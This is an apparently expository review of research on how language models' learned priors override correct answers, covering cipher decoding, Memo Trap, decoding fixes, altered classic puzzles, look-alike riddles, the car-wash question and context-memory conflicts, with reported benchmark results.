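A much-cited audit, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), seems to show that small models endorse actions they have just been told are wrong. Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal that he "should" or "should not" rob the store. Disagreeing with "should not" counted as endorsing the action.

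| Models | "Should" | "Should not" | "Should not" achieve the goal if it requires the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (1 to 4 billion parameters) | 24% | 77% | 100% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% | 57% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% | 44% |

The table gives the share of answers that counted as endorsement. The 77% means that the small models agreed with "should not" 23% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with "should". They mostly disagreed with both wordings, which suggests that they failed to take account of the negation, not that they approved of robbery. The 100% in the last column is even harder to interpret, because that wording changes more than the negation.

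Elkins and Chun checked 198 responses by hand and found that 38% of the apparent endorsements weren't genuine. In many of these, the model's explanation was against the action that its answer seemed to endorse. After correction for this, genuine support across all the models fell slightly under negation, from 34% with "should" to 26% with "should not".

The commercial models were usually steadier. Elkins and Chun scored each model by how far its endorsement rate moved across four wordings, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. In their companion audit of 23 models, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), reasoning also helped in some cases but not all.

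The proposals in both audits were about what someone else should do, and neither audit gave a model a prohibition to obey. Elkins and Chun leave open whether a model that is inconsistent about such proposals would also ignore an instruction not to do something.

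## Tasks whose correct output is an unlikely string

Decoding a cipher, reversing a list of words and counting letters each follow a fixed procedure that gives exactly one correct answer, so these tasks avoid the ambiguity of many negated questions. The answer's probability as a piece of text still strongly affects how well language models do, even though the procedure is the same whether the answer is an ordinary sentence or nonsense.

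### One cipher, three kinds of sentence

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The most common version online, rot-13, uses 13 places, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use it in forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, which gives models many examples to learn from.

For *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on rot-13 and other tasks. They varied the probability of the correct answer by using three sets of sentences.

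| Set | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | News articles | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
| Less likely | The same sentences, with some words swapped for improbable ones of equal length | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
| Unlikely | The second set with the words shuffled, except the first and last | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

The three sets had about the same number of letters to shift, and their coded texts were similarly improbable. As the first section reported, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 53% at reversing a list of words and from 83% to 28% at translating from Pig Latin.

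The probability of the input text mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences into rot-13, so that the output was always gibberish, it scored 21% on likely sentences and 11% on unlikely ones. Trouble with spelling is unlikely to explain any of these results, because both models could spell over 99% of 1,000 test words.

In the most telling test, McCoy and colleagues predicted which mistakes the models would make. They took likely sentences and changed one word in each by a letter or two, so that one sentence ended in "owl" instead of "own". Both models gave the original sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer. GPT-4 also changed "otters" to "others" and "beige responsibility" to "big responsibility". Such changes are useful when the odd word is a typing mistake, but here they replace the correct answer with a more frequent one.

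A model that could decode the cipher perfectly would not need a prior, because only one sentence could have produced the coded text. McCoy and colleagues argue that real models decode it imperfectly, so several sentences remain possible and the prior affects which one the model outputs. In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja". Suppose a model reads a coded letter correctly 95% of the time and spreads the other 5% evenly over the 25 wrong letters. The final "y" in "bjy" then favours "owl" over "own" by 475 to 1 (0.95 to 0.002). If the prior makes "own" 10,000 times likelier than "owl" at the end of the sentence, "own" is still about 21 times likelier overall.

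The less a model knows about a cipher, the more its output should depend on how probable the text is in general, and GPT-4's errors fit this. Its answers differed from the correct sentence by an average of 3.4 single-letter edits on rot-13 and 68.4 on the rarer rot-10, where some answers were famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Other errors came from the prompt. On rot-2, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a decision and the political climate as one about "decryption" and "the programming language of the time", apparently because the instructions were about ciphers.

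Language models are also less accurate when the procedure is rare, even if the answers are equally likely. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. Ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly into ascending order and 80% into descending order.

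### What thinking changed

OpenAI trained its 2024 model o1 with reinforcement learning to think before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version on four of the earlier tasks. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the 45-point gap between them is no smaller than GPT-4's 38-point gap. On all four tasks, o1 also tended to use more thinking tokens when the answer was unlikely.

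Thinking helped more with rare procedures than with unlikely outputs. For example, o1 correctly formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. A difference between common and rare procedures reappeared on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting lists in which every word began with "i".

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the prior could still affect the answer when a model thinks first. It could distort the text of the thinking, or bias the choice between several lines of thought toward one that ends in a normal sentence because that seems more plausible. They couldn't test either idea because OpenAI disclosed only the number of thinking tokens. They cite evidence for the first from *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which studied models that wrote out their decoding. That study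 used shift ciphers because they separate difficulty from familiarity. A larger shift takes more steps, but rot-13 is much more common online than rot-2.

The evidence on later reasoning models is less direct. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, often got names wrong when decrypting two harder ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so a prior would help little with them, but the ciphers themselves could also have caused the errors. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks with one correct answer, and accuracy collapsed once the output passed a certain length. It didn't compare likely answers with unlikely ones, so the cause may be an accumulation of small errors. These models had no access to tools. A model that can run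 code may avoid the problem, since a program shifts letters the same way whether or not they form real words.

### Memo Trap

In Memo Trap, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the frequent answer is a text that many models have memorized, whereas in a cipher task it is only a more likely sentence than the correct one. One example asks the model to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", and the model must choose between "heavy" and "fonder". The task has 936 such examples.

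McKenzie and colleagues found that accuracy fell with every increase in size in most model families. OPT and PaLM recovered slightly at their largest sizes, but both still started above chance and ended below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model. Larger models reproduce their training text better, so they had probably memorized more of the quotations well enough to give the familiar ending instead of the correct one.

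One objection is that a model that chooses the memorised word could still obey the instruction by continuing the sentence, as in "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy". McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a full stop to each option. Their printed example already has full stops, so the objection may apply to only some of the items. It would explain why larger models do worse only if they favoured such longer endings more often than smaller models.

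When Wei and colleagues put one solved example in the prompt, PaLM's performance no longer fell steadily as the model got larger on any of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks.

### Is the correct answer already there?

A model that gives a likely but wrong string may never have worked out the right one, or it may have worked it out and then written something else. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the second kind of failure in Llama 3 8B. Asked to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place, the model listed all seven letters correctly, i-n-f-i-d-e-l, but then answered "infield". The model writes in tokens, and "in" is a more likely first token than "inf". *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar case in which GPT-4o reasoned correctly about a cipher and then gave a wrong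 final answer.

Llama 3 showed an even clearer bias when it counted letters in a list. It did well when the list's length was a multiple of ten but scored 0% on most other lengths. Liyi Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt and by *fine-tuning* the model (training it a little further on a specific task).

| | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
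|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Told not to rely on its prior | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned throughout | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuned in one layer only | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The extra sentence contains no information about the answer, so the gains on counting and acronyms are good evidence that the model already had much of the ability these tasks require. But the sentence could also have prompted the model to count more carefully, which would raise accuracy without changing the prior. The gain on ciphers was too small to rule out chance.

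Fine-tuning used only 2,000 to 8,000 examples, and none of the test answers appeared among them. For example, a model that learned to output "43" for a list of 43 letters hadn't seen 43 as an answer during fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that the information was already in the model. Keeping the test answers out of the fine-tuning data rules out memorisation, but the model could still have learned the procedure during fine-tuning, just as someone who practises a cipher on 2,000 words can decode new ones.

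Two further results support the researchers' interpretation. Fine-tuning helped much less on multiplication and on writing a set number of letters, where every correct answer is a rare string and no frequent answer competes with it. After fine-tuning, counting errors also became more common as lists got longer, as one would expect from genuine miscounting, and the peaks at multiples of ten disappeared.

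To locate the prior, the researchers first had the model guess the decoded word before it saw any coded text, which gave a ranking of the words it favours without evidence. They then had the model decode real ciphers and applied the *logit lens*, a method that converts a middle layer's internal state into scores for the next token. Most of the 32 layers ranked words in line with the prior either on all questions or on none. This suggests that the prior is stronger at some stages of the computation than at others, though a correlation can't show that those layers cause the errors.

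Simpler attempts to extract the answer failed. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal states scored close to 0% on answers they had not seen in training. It also didn't help to shift those states along a direction that earlier work had linked to following the prompt rather than the prior.

### A direction for common words

The simplest prior is how often each token occurs in text overall, whatever comes before it. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that language models store this *unigram prior* along a single direction in the matrix that turns their final internal state into token scores. It was present in all four model families they examined, and it lets them split a prediction into two factors:

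p(token | context) ∝ p_unigram(token)^λ × L(token)

L measures how well the token fits the context, and λ measures how much overall frequency counts. At λ = 1 the frequency prior has full strength, at 0 it has no effect, and below 0 the model favours rare tokens. λ fell as a passage supplied more coherent context but stayed high when the researchers shuffled its words.

Reducing λ can lead a model to produce an answer to which it already gives some probability. In one school maths problem, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct divided cookies among four friends and left out the host of the party. It had given 16% probability to the word "invited", which leads to counting the host, but a comma and the word "and" were both more likely. With λ cut to 65% of its normal value, "invited" ranked first and the model reached the right answer.

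On 1,536 such problems, the same cut removed 14.3% of the model's errors, or about 27 problems. Amplifying the prior made results worse. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on nine models. All nine improved at their best setting, but the gain was statistically significant in only two. Choosing the best of several settings afterwards makes some improvement likely even if the method has no effect.

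This study supports the idea that a correct token can be among a model's candidates but ranked below another. It is less relevant to Memo Trap, because "fonder" is rare overall and likely only after the opening of the proverb (see the first section), so a weaker unigram prior would, if anything, favour the memorised ending. Liyi Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the unigram prior, and Llama 3's accuracy rose to 19.8% on counting but fell to 6.7% on acronyms.

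The same distinction helps explain the effect of scale. Liu and colleagues found that larger models generally rely less on the unigram prior, which is the overall frequency of each word. They found the same for 12 of 13 models with extra training in reasoning or mathematics. A larger model can rely less on word frequency and still be more likely to complete a famous quotation, because it has learned the quotation better.

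### Subtracting the habit

*Contrastive decoding* changes how a model picks the next token without changing its weights. The model runs once on the full prompt and once on a version without the instruction. The second run shows what the model would write without the instruction, and subtracting its token scores from those of the first run brings out the instruction's effect.

Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, give each token a new score:

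L = L_O + α(L_O − L_W)

L_O is the token's score with the original prompt, L_W is its score with the weakened one, and α sets the strength of the correction. The scores are logarithms, so adding the difference multiplies a token's odds by the factor the instruction raised them by. The invented numbers below are odds relative to "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

| Next word | Full prompt | Without the instruction | Combined, α = 1 | Combined, α = 2 |
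|---|---|---|---|---|
| fonder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| heavy | 1/4 | 1/64 | 4 | 64 |
| purple | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000,000 | 1/10 | 100 |

The instruction makes "heavy" 16 times likelier, which isn't enough to override the more likely answer. Multiplying by 16 once more gives odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. But "purple" is a very poor answer with either prompt, and the instruction happens to make it 1,000 times likelier, so at α = 2 it becomes the top answer. Douglas and colleagues warn that a large α amplifies noise in this way.

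With α = 2, Prior-Aware Decoding beat ordinary decoding in 41 of 44 combinations of model and task, with a median relative improvement of 40%. The tests covered eleven models and four tasks, including Redefine and a task that asks for the alphabet with one letter left out. The reported average gain is 30 percentage points, but the individual results average only about 15. On Redefine, the mean probability of a correct answer rose from 57% to 73%, even though removing the instruction had barely changed the models' predictions. Some inverse scaling remained at every value of α.

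Yuji Zhang and colleagues designed CoDA to counter knowledge overshadowing. It automatically identifies which part of the prompt the model is neglecting by masking words in turn and checking how the predictions change. It then scores each token mainly by the difference between the runs with the full and masked prompts, without adding the original score back. In the example, "heavy" would get a factor of 16 and "fonder" a factor of 1. "Purple" would get 1,000, but CoDA discards any token with less than 1% of the top token's probability under the full prompt.

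On the proverbs in Memo Trap, CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 28.8% to 41.9% and that of Mistral-7b from 31.3% to 42.5%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy only to 30.1% and 35.2%, respectively.

The two methods have no test in common, so their gains don't show which is better. Prior-Aware Decoding needs only two runs per token, but someone has to separate the instruction from the rest of the prompt and choose α. For prompts that are hard to split, Douglas and colleagues instead tried adding an instruction to consider only the most recent text, and the average gain was below one point. CoDA doesn't require splitting the prompt, but it needs extra runs to find the neglected words. Both methods need the model's token scores, and Douglas and colleagues could get only the top five for some OpenAI models.

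## Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

When a famous puzzle appears many times in a language model's training data, its solution usually does too. If someone changes a detail so that the solution no longer applies, the old solution is still the most frequent answer in that data. Memo Trap prompts include an instruction to depart from the familiar text, but an altered puzzle does not, so the model has to detect the change from the puzzle alone.

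### The hundred lockers

A hundred closed lockers stand in a row. One person opens them all, a second closes every second locker, and a third changes every third locker, opening it if closed and closing it if open. This continues until a hundred people have passed. How many lockers are open at the end?

Each locker changes once for every whole number that divides its number. Divisors usually come in pairs, such as 1 and 12, 2 and 6, and 3 and 4 for locker 12, so most lockers change an even number of times and end up closed. Only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, because one divisor pairs with itself. The answer is therefore 10, since the open lockers are 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100.

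If the procedure stops after the second person, the even-numbered lockers are closed and the odd-numbered ones are open, so the answer is 50. Google Gemini's answer was still 10.

The altered version comes from Unpuzzles, a set of 97 well-known puzzles, each paired with a version that a small edit makes trivial. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) present the set in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. All ten models they tested did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. The table shows six of the models.

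| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Human annotators found assumptions or steps from the original solution in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers. In 22 of those, o1 had reproduced the old solution almost exactly. One example is a well-known question about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. The original asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or both a bank teller and a feminist activist, and the correct answer is a bank teller. The altered version states that she is a feminist activist and asks whether she is more likely to be a feminist activist or a bank teller. o1 explained the original question and chose the bank teller.

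A model can show the same habit even when its final answer is correct. In another puzzle, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. An argument using remainders after division by 3 proves that they can never all become the same colour. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it reused the argument about remainders, which shows only that an all-maroon island isn't ruled out, not that the chameleons can reach it.

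To test whether the familiar wording caused the failures, Malek and colleagues reworded 64 of the trivial puzzles with new settings, for example replacing chameleons with football fans. All nine models in this test improved, by 5 to 19 percentage points. Two selection steps probably exaggerate the gain. The puzzle writers had instructions to keep editing the original puzzles until large models answered them incorrectly, and the researchers initially kept a reworded version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Even with the new wording, o1 solved only 59% of the puzzles, so memorised wording can't explain all of its failures.

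Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested 11 models. They report near-perfect accuracy on the originals. On the variants, the best model, o3, scored 59.7%, and GPT-4o scored 29.5%. Model size did not reliably predict accuracy, since the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.7%, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One variant has three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the usual version, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance that at least two collide is 3/4, because only two of the eight combinations send all three the same way. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so none can collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4.

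### Riddles with nothing to work out

In a familiar riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the day after Sunday.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 pairs, each with a real riddle and a look-alike that has a literal answer. They gave each item ten times to each of nine models, and tested 100 people, who each answered six items.

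| | Real riddles | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to questions that only looked like riddles, the models treated the question as a trick. People tended to make the opposite mistake, taking the question literally in 57.6% of their wrong answers to real riddles.

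To check whether the models had memorised the riddles, the researchers also gave them the first 40% of each real riddle and asked for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of the riddles almost exactly, more than any other model. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to answer the look-alike correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the real riddle and by 0.76 on the look-alike.

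However, a model can memorise a riddle and still answer a changed version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but scored three times as high on the look-alikes. The experiment doesn't show what Google did differently.

The human comparison is less fair than it looks, because the participants were new to the riddles while the models had often memorised them. Only eight of the 600 human trials involved a riddle that the participant already knew, and the researchers excluded those. Someone who knows the cowboy riddle by heart might also answer that the horse is called Monday. A fairer comparison would test people who had just learned the original riddles.

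### Reasoning models that put the usual condition back

Fascendini and colleagues ran no model with thinking switched on. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that thinking often hurt performance, even though it gives a model room to reread the question and check its first answer.

One set of 164 altered problems contains 34 from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 50 from the MATH500 test and 80 variants of ten classic puzzles. One variant concerns Fibonacci's rabbits, which in the original breed every month and produce the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. In the variant, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual sequence.

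The cleanest comparisons use a single model with thinking switched off and then on.

| Model | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on | AIME variants, off | AIME variants, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

Careless reading doesn't explain the Qwen models' drop in accuracy on puzzles. Jang and colleagues had another model judge whether the opening paragraphs of each response showed an understanding of the altered condition. For Qwen3-32B, the share of responses that showed this rose from 84% without thinking to 96% with thinking, while accuracy fell by 30 points. The model usually understood the condition at first but discarded it later in its reasoning.

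When the researchers cut off Qwen3-32B's thinking after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy on the AIME variants rose from 29.6% to 51.5%. But its accuracy on the original AIME problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%, so a strict limit on thinking is not a general solution.

Other results seem to favour thinking. The best performers on both Unpuzzles and Phantom Recall were reasoning models, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute a 30-point gain in OpenAI's models to thinking. But they compared o3 with GPT-4o, which differ in much more than thinking. Malek and colleagues tested two more similar models on the 64 trivial puzzles, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 36%, compared with 53% for the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash.

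The direct comparisons therefore show that thinking often made models from early 2025 worse at altered puzzles, even though the strongest models of that period were reasoning models. By contrast, Gema and colleagues found that thinking mostly helped or made no difference on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. The results may differ because a famous puzzle comes with a whole solution to recall. Thinking helps models retrieve stored facts, as the section on rare facts described, and it may help them retrieve an old solution too. Jang and colleagues did not test this, and they could not identify which part of the reinforcement learning makes reasoning models so rigid.

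### Could the change be a typing mistake?

A model that answers the original puzzle may be making a sensible guess about what the user meant. Many more people copy out the ant puzzle than invent a version in which the ants "randomly pick" a direction that the puzzle has already fixed. One model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", as a helpful teacher might. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence of the riddle results, that questions worded like riddles nearly always contain a trick. They reply that the models still failed to check whether each question contained one.

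Assuming that a changed detail is a typo is most defensible when the change is a single odd word, and it isn't defensible when someone must have added the condition on purpose. Jang and colleagues included a puzzle that stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a reasoning model treated that statement as a typo. A model that suspects a mistake can tell the user and answer both versions, but Malek and colleagues found that models sometimes repeated the old solution without acknowledging any difference.

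Jang and colleagues also tested the idea by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. The best of three versions of this hint raised its accuracy on the AIME variants from 29.6% to 42.7%, close to its score without thinking. Much of the harm from thinking on these problems may therefore have come from the model distrusting the question, although the hint could also have helped by stressing the instructions.

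Reworded puzzles give similar evidence, with o1 failing 41% of them. A question about football fans, for example, has no famous original for the model to restore, so these errors can't be excused as charitable readings of a user's mistake.

### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a question that was not adapted from a famous puzzle spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They have to drive because the car must be there, but most advice about such short distances favours walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly every time.

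Li and colleagues asked seven open models about a car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near and driving if it is far. At each distance they measured

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score s means that the model prefers walking. The car-wash score fell smoothly with distance, as the coffee-shop score did, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. The need for the car only lowered the whole curve, by 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model. If a model had treated the presence of the car as a requirement, s would have been the same negative number at every distance, but no model showed this pattern.

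In the odds arithmetic from the first section, the car is evidence for driving, with a likelihood ratio of between about 7 and 24,000. For six of the models, that was too little to overturn the preference for walking at short distances, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The preference for walking did not strengthen or weaken steadily with model size.

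The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly at every distance because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it only slightly preferred walking (s = 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1). The car lowered its score by about 2.5 on average, which was enough to put driving ahead, even though that shift is near the low end of the range for the seven models.

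The models had to answer immediately, so a model that reasons first might score higher. The experiment also covers only three errands, and the other two are trips to fill a tank and to replace a flat tyre.

### Getting the right answer for the wrong reason

A model could also learn to answer "drive" to questions of this kind, especially after the car-wash question became famous. It would then advise driving even to someone who only wanted to buy a gift card at the car wash. Li and colleagues therefore wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp.

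The score, called *selectivity*, is the probability that a model chooses the more demanding option when that option is necessary, minus the probability that it does so when the option is unnecessary. A model that always chose "drive" would score zero.

| | Chose it when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
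| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 18% of its answers it imposed one that didn't exist. All ten models imposed nonexistent requirements more often than they missed real ones, so a test made up only of car-wash questions would overrate all of them. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

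Questions in which something has to be at the destination remained the hardest. When the requirement applied, the models chose correctly 73% of the time on these questions and 92 to 100% of the time on other kinds. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time on the destination questions.

### Prompts that raise the score

The best-known fix for the car-wash question is a short prompt that makes the model state the situation, the task, the action and the result before it gives advice. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, reports that this raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 85% over 20 trials. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without this structure, so the prompt may not fully explain the perfect score.

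The gain disappeared when Jo put the same four steps into the prompt of more than 60 lines used by a real interview-coaching product. Accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In the first line of one reply, the model recommended walking. It then worked through the four steps and correctly noted that the car had to be there.

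Jo tested only a question whose answer is "drive", so the prompt might simply have made that answer more likely. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing four models on their paired questions with three prompts, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, a list of preconditions, or a breakdown of the goal. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically significant gain in selectivity, of just 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list preconditions left its accuracy unchanged when a requirement applied and made it more likely to impose one when none did.

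Newer models still fail on harder versions of the task. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but contain many numbers that a model could use in a calculation, such as a request for a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to produce a plan in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. The ten other models scored lower. The researchers kept requests that a strong model had already failed, so these figures don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. Both models are well behind the strongest ones of December 2026.

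Many of the failures occurred after the model had detected the problem. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, identified the task as impossible but carried on with it in 44% of cases. Qwen3 similarly detected the altered condition in a puzzle and then abandoned it.

### A theorem about shortcuts

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mathematical account of such errors. In their model, a prompt z contains *keys*, which are cues such as "50 metres" or "car wash". The language model picks out a key k, retrieves a task t that goes with it, such as choosing transport by distance, and then produces an answer y. It doesn't commit to one path but adds up all of them, weighted by how plausible each seems given the prompt:

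P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) P(y | z; k, t)

The prior for each path, π(k, t), is the frequency of the key in the training data multiplied by the frequency of the task among texts that contain the key. Write (k\*, t\*) for the path to the correct answer y\*, and (kₛ, tₛ) for the more common shortcut path to the wrong answer yₛ. The theorem states that, approximately,

P(yₛ | z) / P(y\* | z) ≥ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k\*, t\*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y\* | z; k\*, t\*)] ≥ 1

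If the shortcut path is 50 times as common and each path leads to its own answer 90% of the time, the model favours the wrong answer by about 50 to 1.

The researchers illustrate this with a choice between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. The prompt describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. This rules out Einstein, but "special relativity" appears with Einstein so often that a model may choose Einstein anyway. (The section on negated questions covers the part that "not" plays in such errors.)

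Hu and colleagues tested the account with a benchmark called TrapQA. One part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both, followed by a fact that excludes one. Across eight model setups, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had only the scientists' names to choose from. Models often chose wrongly even when they had answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain those errors. The other part has 500 everyday choices in the style of the car-wash question.

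| Model family | Errors on 500 everyday questions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek | 182 | 36.4% |

The errors fit the theorem, but the theorem cannot explain why the model ignores the decisive detail, because it assumes that the model does so. It first assumes that, once the prompt has made the two keys relevant, nothing else in the prompt changes their relative probability. It then assumes the same about the tasks. In Bayesian terms, both assumptions set the likelihood ratio to 1, so the posterior odds of the two paths equal the prior odds. If the prior favours the shortcut, the posterior must favour it too.

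Hu and colleagues defend the assumption for cases where the two keys rarely appeared together in training, so the model never learned which one matters when they conflict. They add that a model trained on the keys together can use the prompt to choose between them and may avoid the error. This hypothesis is reasonable, and one could test it by counting how often pairs of keys appear together in an open training corpus.

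The car-wash sweep suggests that the assumption is too strong even for the researchers' own example. In all seven models, the need for the car shifted the odds towards driving by a factor of at least 7. A more realistic version would divide the theorem's prior ratio by the factor by which the prompt favours the correct path, as in the odds arithmetic from the first section. Under this version, a model can use the decisive detail and still answer wrongly, as six of the seven did.

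## Documents and pictures that contradict memory

Retrieval works well for facts that a model lacks, because little competes with the retrieved answer. In a *context-memory conflict*, a document in the prompt gives one answer, but the model's parametric memory favours another.

Researchers test whether a model relies on a document or on its memory by changing a fact in the document and asking about it. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model could answer "London", following the document, or "Warsaw", from memory.

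The correct answer depends on the situation. Someone who asks what the document contains wants "London". The model's memory can also be out of date. Argentina were football's world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before the match should change its answer after reading a report of it. But if the document is wrong, the frequent answer is true and the model should keep it. Most of the experiments below use incorrect documents, so a model that follows documents more often is not necessarily better.

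### Stubborn models and gullible ones

Two early studies seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, 2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name, and models ignored the change about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, 2024) instead gave models fluent passages of counter-evidence, and the models accepted about 96% of them.

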